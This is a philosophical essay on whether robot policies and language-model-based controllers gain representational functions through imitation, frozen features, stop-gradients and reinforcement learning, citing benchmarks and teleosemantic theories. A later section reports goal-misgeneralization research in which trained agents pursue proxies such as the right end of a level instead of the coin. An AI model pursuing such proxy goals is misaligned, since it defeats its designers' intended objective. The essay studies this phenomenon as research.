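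If selecting the data is enough, however, the argument also applies to text. Suppose the editors of an encyclopaedia delete every false sentence about mugs. Each remaining sentence is there because of how mugs are, so a language model trained only on this encyclopaedia would also acquire states with the function of tracking mugs. Coelho Mollo and Millière might welcome this, given their view of training for true answers. But anyone who thinks robots differ from text-only models in this respect cannot explain the difference by filtering.

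Developers can also select whole networks. A team may save ten versions of a policy during training, try each on a robot, and keep the one that lifts the most mugs. The team is then selecting by results that the network's own states help to produce. But if all ten versions contain F, this selection explains at most why the team kept a version in which F works slightly better, not why F is there.

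### The sensorigraph

A thought experiment in the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper challenges the claim they now make about robots. They imagined a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that perfectly records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers then cut the recordings into chunks of, say, five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each chunk from the ones before it. The S-model could generate streams of sight, sound and movement that nobody could tell apart from a real person's.

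Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that the S-model would have extremely rich links between words, sensations and movements, but that such links do not amount to reference to things in the world. The S-model learns from data that other people produced by interacting with the world, and like a language model, it is trained to predict the next item. They thought its data would contain far more information about the world than text does, but saw this as a difference of degree. They mentioned Gato, a network trained on text, images, the forces in a robot's joints and button presses, as a much simpler relative of the S-model.

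The thought experiment no longer appears in the 2025 version, which discusses vision-language-action models instead. But a policy that learns only from demonstrations is very similar to an S-model, because both learn to predict the next movement from recorded sensations and movements. The policy's output later drives a motor, but that doesn't change why training kept F. If predicting recorded movements doesn't select an S-model's states for successful action, it doesn't do so for OpenVLA's states either.

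Filtering is one difference, because the S-model has to predict every dropped mug in a recorded life as accurately as the successful grasps. The 2023 argument was only that sensorimotor links do not guarantee reference, so predicting the streams might still favour states that track their causes, as Coelho Mollo and Millière believe predicting some text does. On that reasoning, both the S-model and OpenVLA could have distal functions, but these would come from prediction and not from the success of actions, as was later claimed.

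### What imitation-trained policies respond to

Imitation can select for the wrong cue, a problem researchers call causal confusion. In the standard example, from 2019, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show the dashboard, they include a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for more than a moment, so the light reliably predicts that the driver will keep braking. The network can lower its loss by braking when the light is on, without learning to look for pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never brake at all. If a state's function depends on why training kept it, the state behind this behaviour has the function of detecting a dashboard light.

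More recent tests change the scene and check whether a trained policy still succeeds. Most build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects according to written instructions. *Afford-VLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO's standard tests largely use fixed object layouts, camera positions and starting positions for the arm. A policy can therefore score well by repeating what worked in that arrangement.

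*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. It tested ten models, including one that had also learned from rewards. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark contains 10,030 variants of the original tasks, 1,525 of which change the layout, and under its standard protocol a policy trains only on the original demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

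The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the models that Fei and colleagues tested and two from October 2026. π0 is an early model in Physical Intelligence's series, and OpenVLA-OFT is an improved OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist. The results for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026) and those for ΔWAM from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Object layout changed |
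|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 79.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 58.4 |

ΔWAM has less of this fragility. When the arm started in a different position, it succeeded in 96.2% of trials, while none of the ten models in the 2025 study succeeded in more than about half. ΔWAM did worst when the camera was moved or the layout changed. The best model compared with ΔWAM succeeded in 75.8% of trials with a moved camera.

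The camera results are weak evidence about whether a policy detects objects. In the original tasks, a given place in the image always corresponds to the same place on the table. Moving the camera changes this correspondence, so a policy could locate the mug in the image perfectly and still send the gripper to the wrong spot. OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7%, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera, presumably because the test moves only the outside camera and leaves the wrist view unchanged.

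Changes to the layout are more informative, because the camera and the table stay where they were. Fei and colleagues split these changes into adding extra objects and moving the target object. In five of the models, adding objects lowered the success rate only slightly, whereas moving the target lowered it a lot. They take the first result as evidence that these models attend to the target, and the second as evidence that the models had memorised its position. But memorisation would explain both results, because an extra bottle elsewhere on the table would not affect a policy that reaches for a memorised position.

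Such a policy might still need its cameras, for instance to see where its own gripper is. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

Their tests of language point the same way. With the instruction left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, and much worse only on the long, multi-step ones. When "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models usually went on to carry out the original task. The loss can explain this. If a given scene always came with the same instruction in training, then

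p(a | x, ℓ) = p(a | x),

because anyone who knows the scene already knows the instruction. Using the instruction can't lower the loss, so training gives the network no reason to connect the words "alphabet soup" with the can.

Good performance on reworded instructions can have other causes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the system w²VLA performs just as well when the wording changes because a separate planner handles the instruction, so the rewording never reaches the part that produces movements. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, warn against inferring from a robot's success what language contributed to it, and against assuming that words are better grounded the closer they are to motor output. Of the 105 papers they reviewed, 85 included a comparison that isolated the role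 the paper gave to language. A robot's success is equally weak evidence that it represents objects. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2025) argues that many complex tasks, including some navigation, require only a tight loop between perception and action, with no representation of objects or scenes.

### From the tests back to the training

A policy may have a state for detecting the target and still fail a robustness test, because the error may arise later in the network. w²VLA's success rate falls to 67.3% when the layout changes, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* attributes this to the part that produces movements, which has trouble adapting its path to unfamiliar positions. *RoboSeed* cautions that the kinds of change differ in difficulty, so comparing their success rates does not establish what causes the failures.

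The tests are more useful as a clue to what the training data rewarded. If the soup can stood in nearly the same place in every demonstration, tracking it could hardly lower the loss, as in the case of a small σ. These demonstrations also lack the variety that Schulte's theory requires. On a theory like Millikan's, successful grasps could make up for this uniformity, as they did for the robot with the bolted camera and the single white mug, but a policy trained only by imitation made no grasps of its own during training. So on either theory, training on the standard LIBERO demonstrations does little to give a policy functions to detect objects.

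Demonstrations in which objects vary widely in position, appearance and surroundings are a better source of functions to detect objects. Training on them can select for states in the policy that track an object through these changes, because the demonstrators tracked it. Whether those states have the function of detecting the object or of anticipating the demonstrator depends on whether a theory of function allows a function to come from the demonstrator's success rather than the robot's own.

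Few robot policies learn to process images from demonstrations alone. Developers usually start from a vision-language network already trained on huge numbers of captioned images. OpenVLA may therefore have had a state that distinguished soup cans from sauce bottles before its first demonstration. If so, imitation only connected that state, more or less well, to the movements of an arm.

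## Do features taken over from a language model gain new functions in a robot?

Connecting an existing state to a robot arm might give the state a new function, or might only put an old function to a new use. Suppose a language model has a state, G, that is active whenever the text is about a mug, and engineers build a robot policy on top of that model. When somebody types "pick up the mug", G becomes active and the gripper closes around a handle. It is disputed whether training on text could give G the function of detecting mugs. If we assume that it didn't, the question is whether connecting G to the robot can give it that function.

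Several vision-language-action models start from a pretrained language model because more text is available than any other kind of data. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, point out that living things develop in the opposite order, first learning by moving among objects and handling them, with language building on that in humans. An animal's state for graspable things therefore probably persists for reasons similar to those for which it arose. G arose because it helped to predict text, and if it persists in a robot, it may do so for a different reason or for no reason.

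### A planner that the results never change

Google's SayCan uses a language model only to choose what the robot does next. As Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the model, PaLM, receives a request and a list of short skill descriptions, and gives the probability that each description is a good next step. A separate network, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the robot would complete the skill from where it is. The system runs the skill with the highest score, where

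score = p(description | request) × p(success | description, scene).

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and PaLM assigns 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". No sponge is in view, so the value function assigns 0.1 to picking one up and 0.9 to finding one. Multiplying each skill's two numbers gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84% of 101 requests and successfully carried out 74% of the requests. Without the value function, it chose a suitable plan for 67%.

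The robot's results did train one part of SayCan, the value functions, which learned from rewards of 1 for a successful attempt at a skill and 0 for a failure. An attempt counted as successful if two of three people who watched the video agreed that it was. But PaLM was not used in those attempts, and no result ever changed its parameters. While running, SayCan adds each skill's description to PaLM's prompt without recording whether the skill worked. So if G is a state in PaLM, it was selected entirely through training on text.

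Ahn and colleagues also tried the language model FLAN in place of PaLM, and the share of requests carried out fell from 74% to 61%. If a team kept PaLM for this reason, its choice would explain why the robot contains PaLM but not why PaLM contains G, just as with the team that chose among ten saved policies. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the general point with a school that admits only children who can already read. Its admissions policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any one child can.

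### A frozen state with new connections

SayCan contains a second language model, a sentence encoder that turns each skill description into a vector. The networks that move the arm receive this vector along with the camera image. The engineers froze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed while the other networks learned. Unlike PaLM's outputs, the encoder's vectors were used in the robot's attempts. The vector for "pick up the sponge" helped to steer the arm, and training adjusted how the arm responded to it.

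On Dretske's 1988 theory, G can gain a function even if it belongs to a frozen network like this one. When the rat learned to press a lever while a lamp was on, learning changed what its internal state caused, but didn't need to change how that state responded to the lamp. In the same way, training could connect a frozen G to the gripper because G correlates with mugs. Shea's theory also doesn't require learning to have changed the state itself, only that the state's correlation with mugs helps to explain an outcome that learning stabilised.

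The new connections can also feed into the language model. If engineers train only the small network that passes image vectors to the language model, G can start responding to photographs of mugs without any change to its own parameters, much as the kangaroo rat's state R came to respond to a new smell. Any function G gains this way depends on the signal used to train the connecting network, so if that signal came from captions, all the doubts about captions apply.

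Someone who thinks a state has a function only if it was itself selected will reply that only the connection has gained a function, and that it merely uses G as input. This disagreement seems to matter little. Both sides can explain the grasp in the same way, by saying that the arm moves as it does because G was correlated with mugs during training.

However, freezing often fails in practice. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence froze a vision-language backbone, trained only the new parts that produce movements, and reported 0% performance. They say this happened because such backbones are not trained on robot data beforehand. Developers therefore usually train the backbone on robot data too.

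### What a stop-gradient stops

Researchers made RT-2, Google's first vision-language-action model, by training an existing vision-language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Kai Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). When the model predicts a movement wrongly in such training, the error is used to compute a gradient, which is a measure of how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The gradient passes back through the whole network, so a badly predicted grasp can change G.

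Physical Intelligence's π0 adds a smaller network, the action expert, which takes the backbone's vectors as input and outputs movements as continuous numbers. π0 can therefore issue commands ten times a second, while models that output movements as tokens issue about one a second. But the action expert starts with random parameters, and Driess and colleagues found that its gradients damage what the backbone has learned. When they instructed π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

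Their remedy, "knowledge insulation", uses a stop-gradient. The action expert still reads the backbone's vectors, but training treats those vectors as fixed numbers when it works out how to reduce the expert's errors. The full loss is

L = −Σ log p(next token) + α × ‖(ω − a) − f‖²,

where a is a recorded movement, ω is random noise, f is the expert's estimate of the difference between them, and α sets the weight of the second term. The second term changes only the action expert. The name "insulation" might suggest that robot data no longer affect the backbone, but the tokens in the first term include recorded movements, which a separate procedure has converted into tokens.

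| Learning signal | Changes the backbone? | Changes the action expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, as tokens | Yes | No |
| Recorded movements, as continuous numbers | No | Yes |
| Captions, questions about images, locations of objects in images | Yes | No |
| Descriptions of what the robot should do next | Yes | No |

Driess and colleagues write that stopping the gradient is sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict movements. So if G is in this backbone, its history includes recorded grasps. But those grasps affected G through movement tokens that the robot doesn't use when it runs, and the action expert, which drives the arm, had no influence on G. In Millikan's frog, by contrast, the visual system and the system that shoots out the tongue evolved to suit each other. This difference probably matters little for what G represents, because both kinds of movement signal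 come from the same recordings and neither depends on whether the robot's own gripper lifted anything.

The captions may matter more. In one experiment, the robot had to put objects absent from its training into an open drawer. Training on image-and-text data alongside the robot data was particularly important for reaching towards the right object. Driess and colleagues suggest that such data protect what the backbone had already learned. If so, the captions may preserve G while the robot learns to grasp.

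### Origin or recent history

In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past. Feathers, for example, probably first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped with flight. On his theory, the function of a pigeon's wing feathers is to help it fly, whereas if function depended on a trait's origin, their function would be insulation.

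Suppose that G formed during training on text and came through robot training unchanged. If a feature's function depends only on its origin, G keeps the function it acquired from text, and robot training cannot add another. This view is simple, but its result is odd. G might have guided a gripper to mugs in millions of rewarded attempts, each of which could have altered it, and its only function would still be to help predict text.

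On the modern-history theory, G can gain a function in the robot and can also lose its old one. If the robot no longer has to predict text, its recent training doesn't maintain G for that purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière also seem to rely on recent history. In their 2026 blog post, they write that states which help a model give true answers "persist through this further training" because they carry relevant information. G's function in the robot would then depend on why G persisted.

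### Left alone or kept

There are at least three ways for G to come through robot training unchanged, and only one of them looks like selection.

If the engineers froze the backbone, G would have survived even if it had ruined every grasp, so its effects don't explain why it persisted. Godfrey-Smith anticipated this problem in biology, accepting that if traits persist mostly through inertia, for example because no variants arise, many claims about their modern-history functions will be false. Robot training could have removed G's connection to the gripper, so on this theory the connection is what training kept because of its effects.

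If the gradient does reach G, G may still stay the same because the robot's task doesn't depend on it, or because any change would make the robot's predictions worse. Let w be one of the parameters that produce G, and w* its value after training on text. Near w*, and assuming that the robot's loss is flat there, we can write the loss as

L ≈ L₀ + ½ k (w − w*)².

The gradient is k(w − w*), which is zero at w* whatever k is. The value of k matters once something disturbs w, such as random variation between batches of training data. If k is zero, w stays where the disturbance left it. If k is positive, each training step moves w back towards w* by a fraction ηk of the distance, where η is the step size. With ηk = 0.2, only about 11% of the deviation remains after ten steps. Biologists call the corresponding process in evolution stabilising selection. It removes deviations in either direction,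 so selection keeps the trait the same. A feature that doesn't change during training may therefore still be kept for a reason, provided that the learning signal would have corrected a change.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a parameter that the task doesn't need will fall to about 37% of its original value after 100,000 steps. If a parameter keeps its full value over that period, the gradient has helped maintain it. After 10,000 steps, however, about 90% would remain even without the gradient's help, so survival through a short period of robot training is weak evidence that the gradient maintained the parameter.

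When the loss is a sum of several terms, k is a sum too. In a policy with knowledge insulation, perhaps the captions contribute 1.9 to k and the recorded movements 0.1. The captions would then supply 95% of the pull that keeps G in place, and on the modern-history theory G's function would mainly concern captions, even though G now helps to steer an arm. Researchers could test this by damaging G halfway through training and then continuing with robot data alone. If G recovered, the robot data would be enough to maintain it. (It would still be unclear whether they maintained it for tracking mugs or for predicting what demonstrators do.)

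### Robot skills without robot training?

A model can also control a robot well without any history of selection for doing so. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and was perfect on the piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. No model got even one item of laundry into the washing machine.

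General-purpose language models now compete with systems built for robots. Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, ranks such models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Kai Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, briefly led another benchmark, ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Williams also reports that GPT-6 Astra specified exact gripper positions itself instead of leaving them to a robotics model.

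Most of what OpenAI has published about these models' training suggests little focus on robots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and emphasises computer use. For an older model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists public datasets of text, source code, images with text, and audiovisual recordings. These descriptions don't rule out robot data, and OpenAI had a robotics team from 2024. But Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers expected progress in robotics to come from video-generation models such as Sora. They changed their approach after the general-purpose models proved able to control robots. This suggests that the ability to control robots was largely a by-product of training for other things.

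If so, the score of 61 out of 100 doesn't show that any state in GPT-6.2 Astra has the function of guiding a hand to an abacus bead. Perhaps training on computer tasks strengthened a state for locating a named item in an image, because clicks in the right place led to success. That state would already have its function before the humanoid test, and the test would not add a new one. The failures don't show what function a state has either, as was also true in the robustness tests of robot policies.

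Part of the competence may also lie outside the language model. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The part that was trained for movement is then separate from the language model, as in SayCan.

The humanoid test did include some learning from results. Before the scored episodes of each task, the model had five practice episodes, after which Artificial Analysis kept only the files the model had written, such as notes and code. Suppose the hand lands 3 cm to the left of a bead in the first practice episode, so the model adds a correction to its code and keeps it because the next attempt succeeds. The correction then has a short history of success with the bead, which is simulated but still distinct from the pixels that depict it. Coelho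 Mollo and Millière ask whether content in systems like this belongs to the base model, the whole temporary set-up or a loop that extends over time. If new functions require selection by results, the saved code is a better candidate for having one than any state in the model that wrote it.

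## What does learning from outcomes add?

In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation learning, a robot policy's own movements affect its training. The system acts, and a number called the reward measures how good the result was. A state that guides a successful grasp can then persist because the grasp succeeded, and on Millikan's and Shea's theories this sort of history gives a state a distal function. But training favours a state that tracks an object only if tracking it brings more reward than some easier strategy, and in many training runs it doesn't.

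### How an early action gets credit for a later reward

At each step, the system receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The action changes the situation, and the system receives a new observation and a reward, which is often zero. Training adjusts the system to raise the total reward over an episode, such as one attempt to lift a mug.

The reward may come long after the action that made it possible. A robot may have to turn its wrist before it can reach the handle, but only the lift at the end earns anything. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action it computes the temporal-difference error,

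error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward the action just earned, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The method then changes Q(s, a) so as to remove part of the error.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half of the error. In the first successful attempt, the robot turns its wrist and then lifts the mug, which earns a reward of 1. The error is 0 for the turn and 1 for the lift, so the estimate for the lift rises to 0.5. In the second attempt, the turn leads to a situation where the best estimate is 0.5. The error for the turn is now 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so its estimate rises to about 0.23. This estimate rises because the turn leads to the lift, even though the turn itself has never earned a reward.

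Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters θ directly. For each action a that the policy took after observation o, the change is

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log p(a | o).

Here p(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave the action, ∇ log p(a | o) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and η is the step size. A is the advantage, which is the reward that followed the action minus the average reward from that point. If the robot lifts the mug in six attempts out of ten, a success has an advantage of 0.4 and a failure has one of −0.6. Training therefore makes the movements in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. In imitation of filtered recordings, by contrast, the failures are removed from the data, so they don't make any movement less probable.

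### Goals and what they leave open

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning from outcomes gives a system goals, which an ordinary image classifier lacks. He starts from Dretske's view of agency. On this view, the rat that learned to press a lever while a lamp was on counts as an agent, since its internal state came to cause the pressing partly because it indicated that the lamp was on.

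AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions. It learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Some pattern of activity inside it presumably correlates with images of pandas, and training preserved the link from this pattern to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin concludes from this that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but like a heart, it has a function without pursuing a goal.

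Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they make possible later. AlexNet's answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next, and its training compares each answer only with the label for that image. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. A move that leaves the score unchanged may put DQN in a position to score later. The temporal-difference error passes credit back to that move, so DQN then makes it because of what it tends to lead to.

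Butlin also imagines a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even though it behaves the same way, because instrumental value shaped only the data it copied. This fits the doubt about robot policies that learn only from demonstrations, where the successes are the demonstrator's.

But Butlin's paper isn't about representation, and having a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting distal objects. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't count as an agent for Butlin, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A robot that makes one grasp per attempt, with each attempt independent of the last, would fail the same test, although its rewards could still depend on real mugs. DQN may have the goal of getting a high score while the states that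 guide its moves have only the function of responding to patterns on the screen.

Two further claims would connect the goal to detecting objects in the world. The first is that the reward depended on a distal condition, meaning a condition in the world beyond the system's inputs. The second is that training let an internal state guide action because that state correlated with the distal condition.

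### A mug beside a photograph

Suppose that in every attempt the robot faces a mug and a life-size photograph of one, in random positions, and has time to reach for only one. Lifting the mug earns a reward of 1. If the policy responds only to mug-like pixels, it reaches for the photograph half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Reaching for the mug then has an advantage of 0.5, and reaching for the photograph has an advantage of −0.5. Training will strengthen any state that distinguishes the mug from the photograph, such as one that responds to how a real handle shifts against the background when the camera moves. A policy that uses this state can earn close to 1.

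The photograph would have no such effect if it stood alone and a failed grasp carried no penalty. Every movement would then receive zero reward, so training would not favour ignoring the photograph. Reward can teach the system to distinguish the mug from the photograph only if ignoring the photograph brings more reward than reaching for it, for instance because a real mug is next to it.

How often photographs appear also matters. If a photograph stands beside the mug in 1% of attempts, and the policy otherwise always succeeds, confusing the two lowers its average reward only from 1 to 0.995. If photographs never appear, the confusion doesn't lower the reward. A history of selection can favour a response to one property over a response to another only if the two properties sometimes occurred separately and this affected the result.

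Even with photographs included, the proximal candidates remain, because the new state still responds to a set of images, now "mug-like pixels that shift in the right way". But reward helps to explain why the state responds to this set and not to another. A grasp that followed these images tended to lift something because a mug was there.

On a theory like Millikan's, the lifts could give one of the policy's states a distal function even without the photographs, as long as that state already correlates with mugs and guides the gripper. A reward that depends on an object doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a state.

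### The coin at the end of the level

Rewarding a network for reaching an object can fail to train it to pursue that object. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network still steered the character skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

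Every reward in training came from the coin, but a state that tracked the coin's position would have earned the agent no more than going right. Imitation has the same weakness when the mug is in the same place in every demonstration. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later replication, scattered the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The training levels therefore didn't need to include every position the coin might later have.

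In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, the target was always both yellow and a line, so the rewards don't determine whether the network's states had the function of responding to yellow things or to lines. The preference for colour must have come from something else, such as the design of the network. This is a case of the vertical problem, since colour and shape are properties of the same object.

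A third game shows an effect of passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions. The network earned rewards only for opening chests, but each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A state can have the function of detecting something that is useful only as a means to a reward. Collecting keys had contributed to reward throughout training, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network's states had the function of tracking only chests.

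*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this limit formally. It compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy, such as reaching the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so the maze provides no training signal against the proxy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If at most a proportion ε of mazes distinguish the two goals, training can stop with a policy that pursues the proxy in every maze.

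In two of the three games in their experiments, standard training on randomly drawn mazes produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. In the third game, the threshold was about 1%. Other methods focused training on the mazes where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible reward, and most of these methods needed far fewer mazes that separated the goals. The strongest method, which could calculate the best possible reward exactly, worked at every non-zero proportion tested, down to one maze in 100,000. A difference between goals that rarely shows up in the mazes can therefore shape what a network tracks if training concentrates on it.

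*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first learned with the coin at the right end of each level, then continued to learn without reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It reportedly pursued the coin. The rewards cannot explain this choice, because they fitted getting the coin and reaching the right end equally well. If the agent's states have the function of tracking coins rather than the ends of levels, that function comes partly from the design of the learning algorithm.

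### Fetching the dax

Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, trained an agent in a simulated room where it was much harder to earn rewards without tracking objects. The agent first looks at three objects in turn and receives a made-up name for each, such as "This is a dax". The program then moves the agent and the objects to random positions and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". Lifting the right object earns 1, and lifting a wrong one ends the episode. (Finding each object in the first phase also earns 0.1.)

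The agent has to connect the word with the look of the object and remember this connection until it gets the instruction. It can't rely on a remembered location, because the objects move, or on a permanent link between a word and an object, because the program reassigns the names in every episode. Agents with the two best designs chose the right object 98% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

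Reward alone did not achieve this. Both designs also learned to reconstruct the current image and words from an internal vector, and without this second training signal they still performed no better than chance after a billion steps. So the states that guided the lifting may exist partly because the systems learned to reconstruct pixels and words. Reward could still have given those states, or their connections with action, a new function, as robot training might for a state taken over from a language model.

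The agent's memory also bears on Dretske's requirement that a system be able to recruit new cues without limit. Hill and colleagues' agent still attached new names to objects when tested with fixed parameters, which would seem to prevent a network from recruiting new cues. If it had learned with 20 different objects, it did this almost perfectly even for objects absent from its training. The word "dax" becomes a new cue for reaching towards a particular object, although only for one episode.

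The agent had earned no earlier reward through this link, but its mechanism for forming such links persisted because earlier links had led the agent to the objects named in its instructions. The new link may therefore get a specific function from the mechanism, as an infant's memory of a new face does on Shea's theory.

What the agent treated as a dax depended on which variations it had seen in training. When it saw one member of an unfamiliar category in the first phase and had to pick up a different member in the second, it succeeded only about 55% of the time. An agent trained with such switches succeeded 88% of the time. The original training had never separated an individual object from its category, so tracking the category had brought no extra reward.

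### A robot that practises

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from Physical Intelligence that learned partly from its own attempts to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Each step earns a reward of −1 and a failed attempt brings a large extra penalty, so the policy does best by succeeding quickly. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the robot's observations, including its camera images. Suppose it predicts −40, or 40 more steps, before a movement and −30 after it. The movement's advantage is its own reward plus the change in the prediction, which is −1 − 30 + 40, or 9. If the cloth slips and the prediction falls to −60 instead, the advantage is −21.

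Policy gradients are hard to apply to this type of network, so the policy learns to reproduce all the recorded movements, good and bad. Each movement is labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" during training, and the policy is given the positive label when it later controls the robot. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, adding practice and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

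In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. An internal state that tracked the collar could help, because a shirt folded with the collar down counted as a failure. If such a state gained influence over the folding, it did so partly because of which way the collar really faced, provided that the people who judged the attempts were right.

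The training as a whole is sensitive to instrumental value, because the policy's labels depend on what followed from the robot's own movements. The policy may still look like Butlin's copy of an agent, because it learns to reproduce recorded movements. However, each round starts again from the same pretrained network, not from the version that made the latest attempts, so the final network learns from attempts that its predecessors made.

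If F was already in the pretrained network, it could have guided those attempts in the earlier versions, and their success could have strengthened its link to the arm in the final version. This resembles selection in a line of descent more than learning by one individual, but teleosemantic theories allow functions to come from both. The case for a function is weaker for a state that first appears in the final round, because it guided none of the attempts and its history is closer to imitation.

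Practice is also a small part of the policy's training. The pretraining data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while the 1,200 attempts at the T-shirt task, limited to 200 seconds each, took at most 67 hours in total. Pezzulo and colleagues observe that current systems generally have a much shorter interactive stage than the passive training before it. Many of the network's states may therefore still exist because of captions and demonstrations rather than practice.

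### What a capable agent must contain

A mathematical theorem might seem to offer a shorter route from success to representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action, taken in one state of the environment, leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes the following:

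- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the complete state of the environment and does not choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that a grasp lifts the mug with a probability of 0.8. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways over 100 grasps, by lifting the mug at most k times or by lifting it more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 79, and "at most k" from 80 onwards. The switch at 80 out of 100 reveals the probability of 0.8. For agents that fall short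 of the ideal, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.8, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value. The goals must take several steps, because Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results may contain no information about the probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

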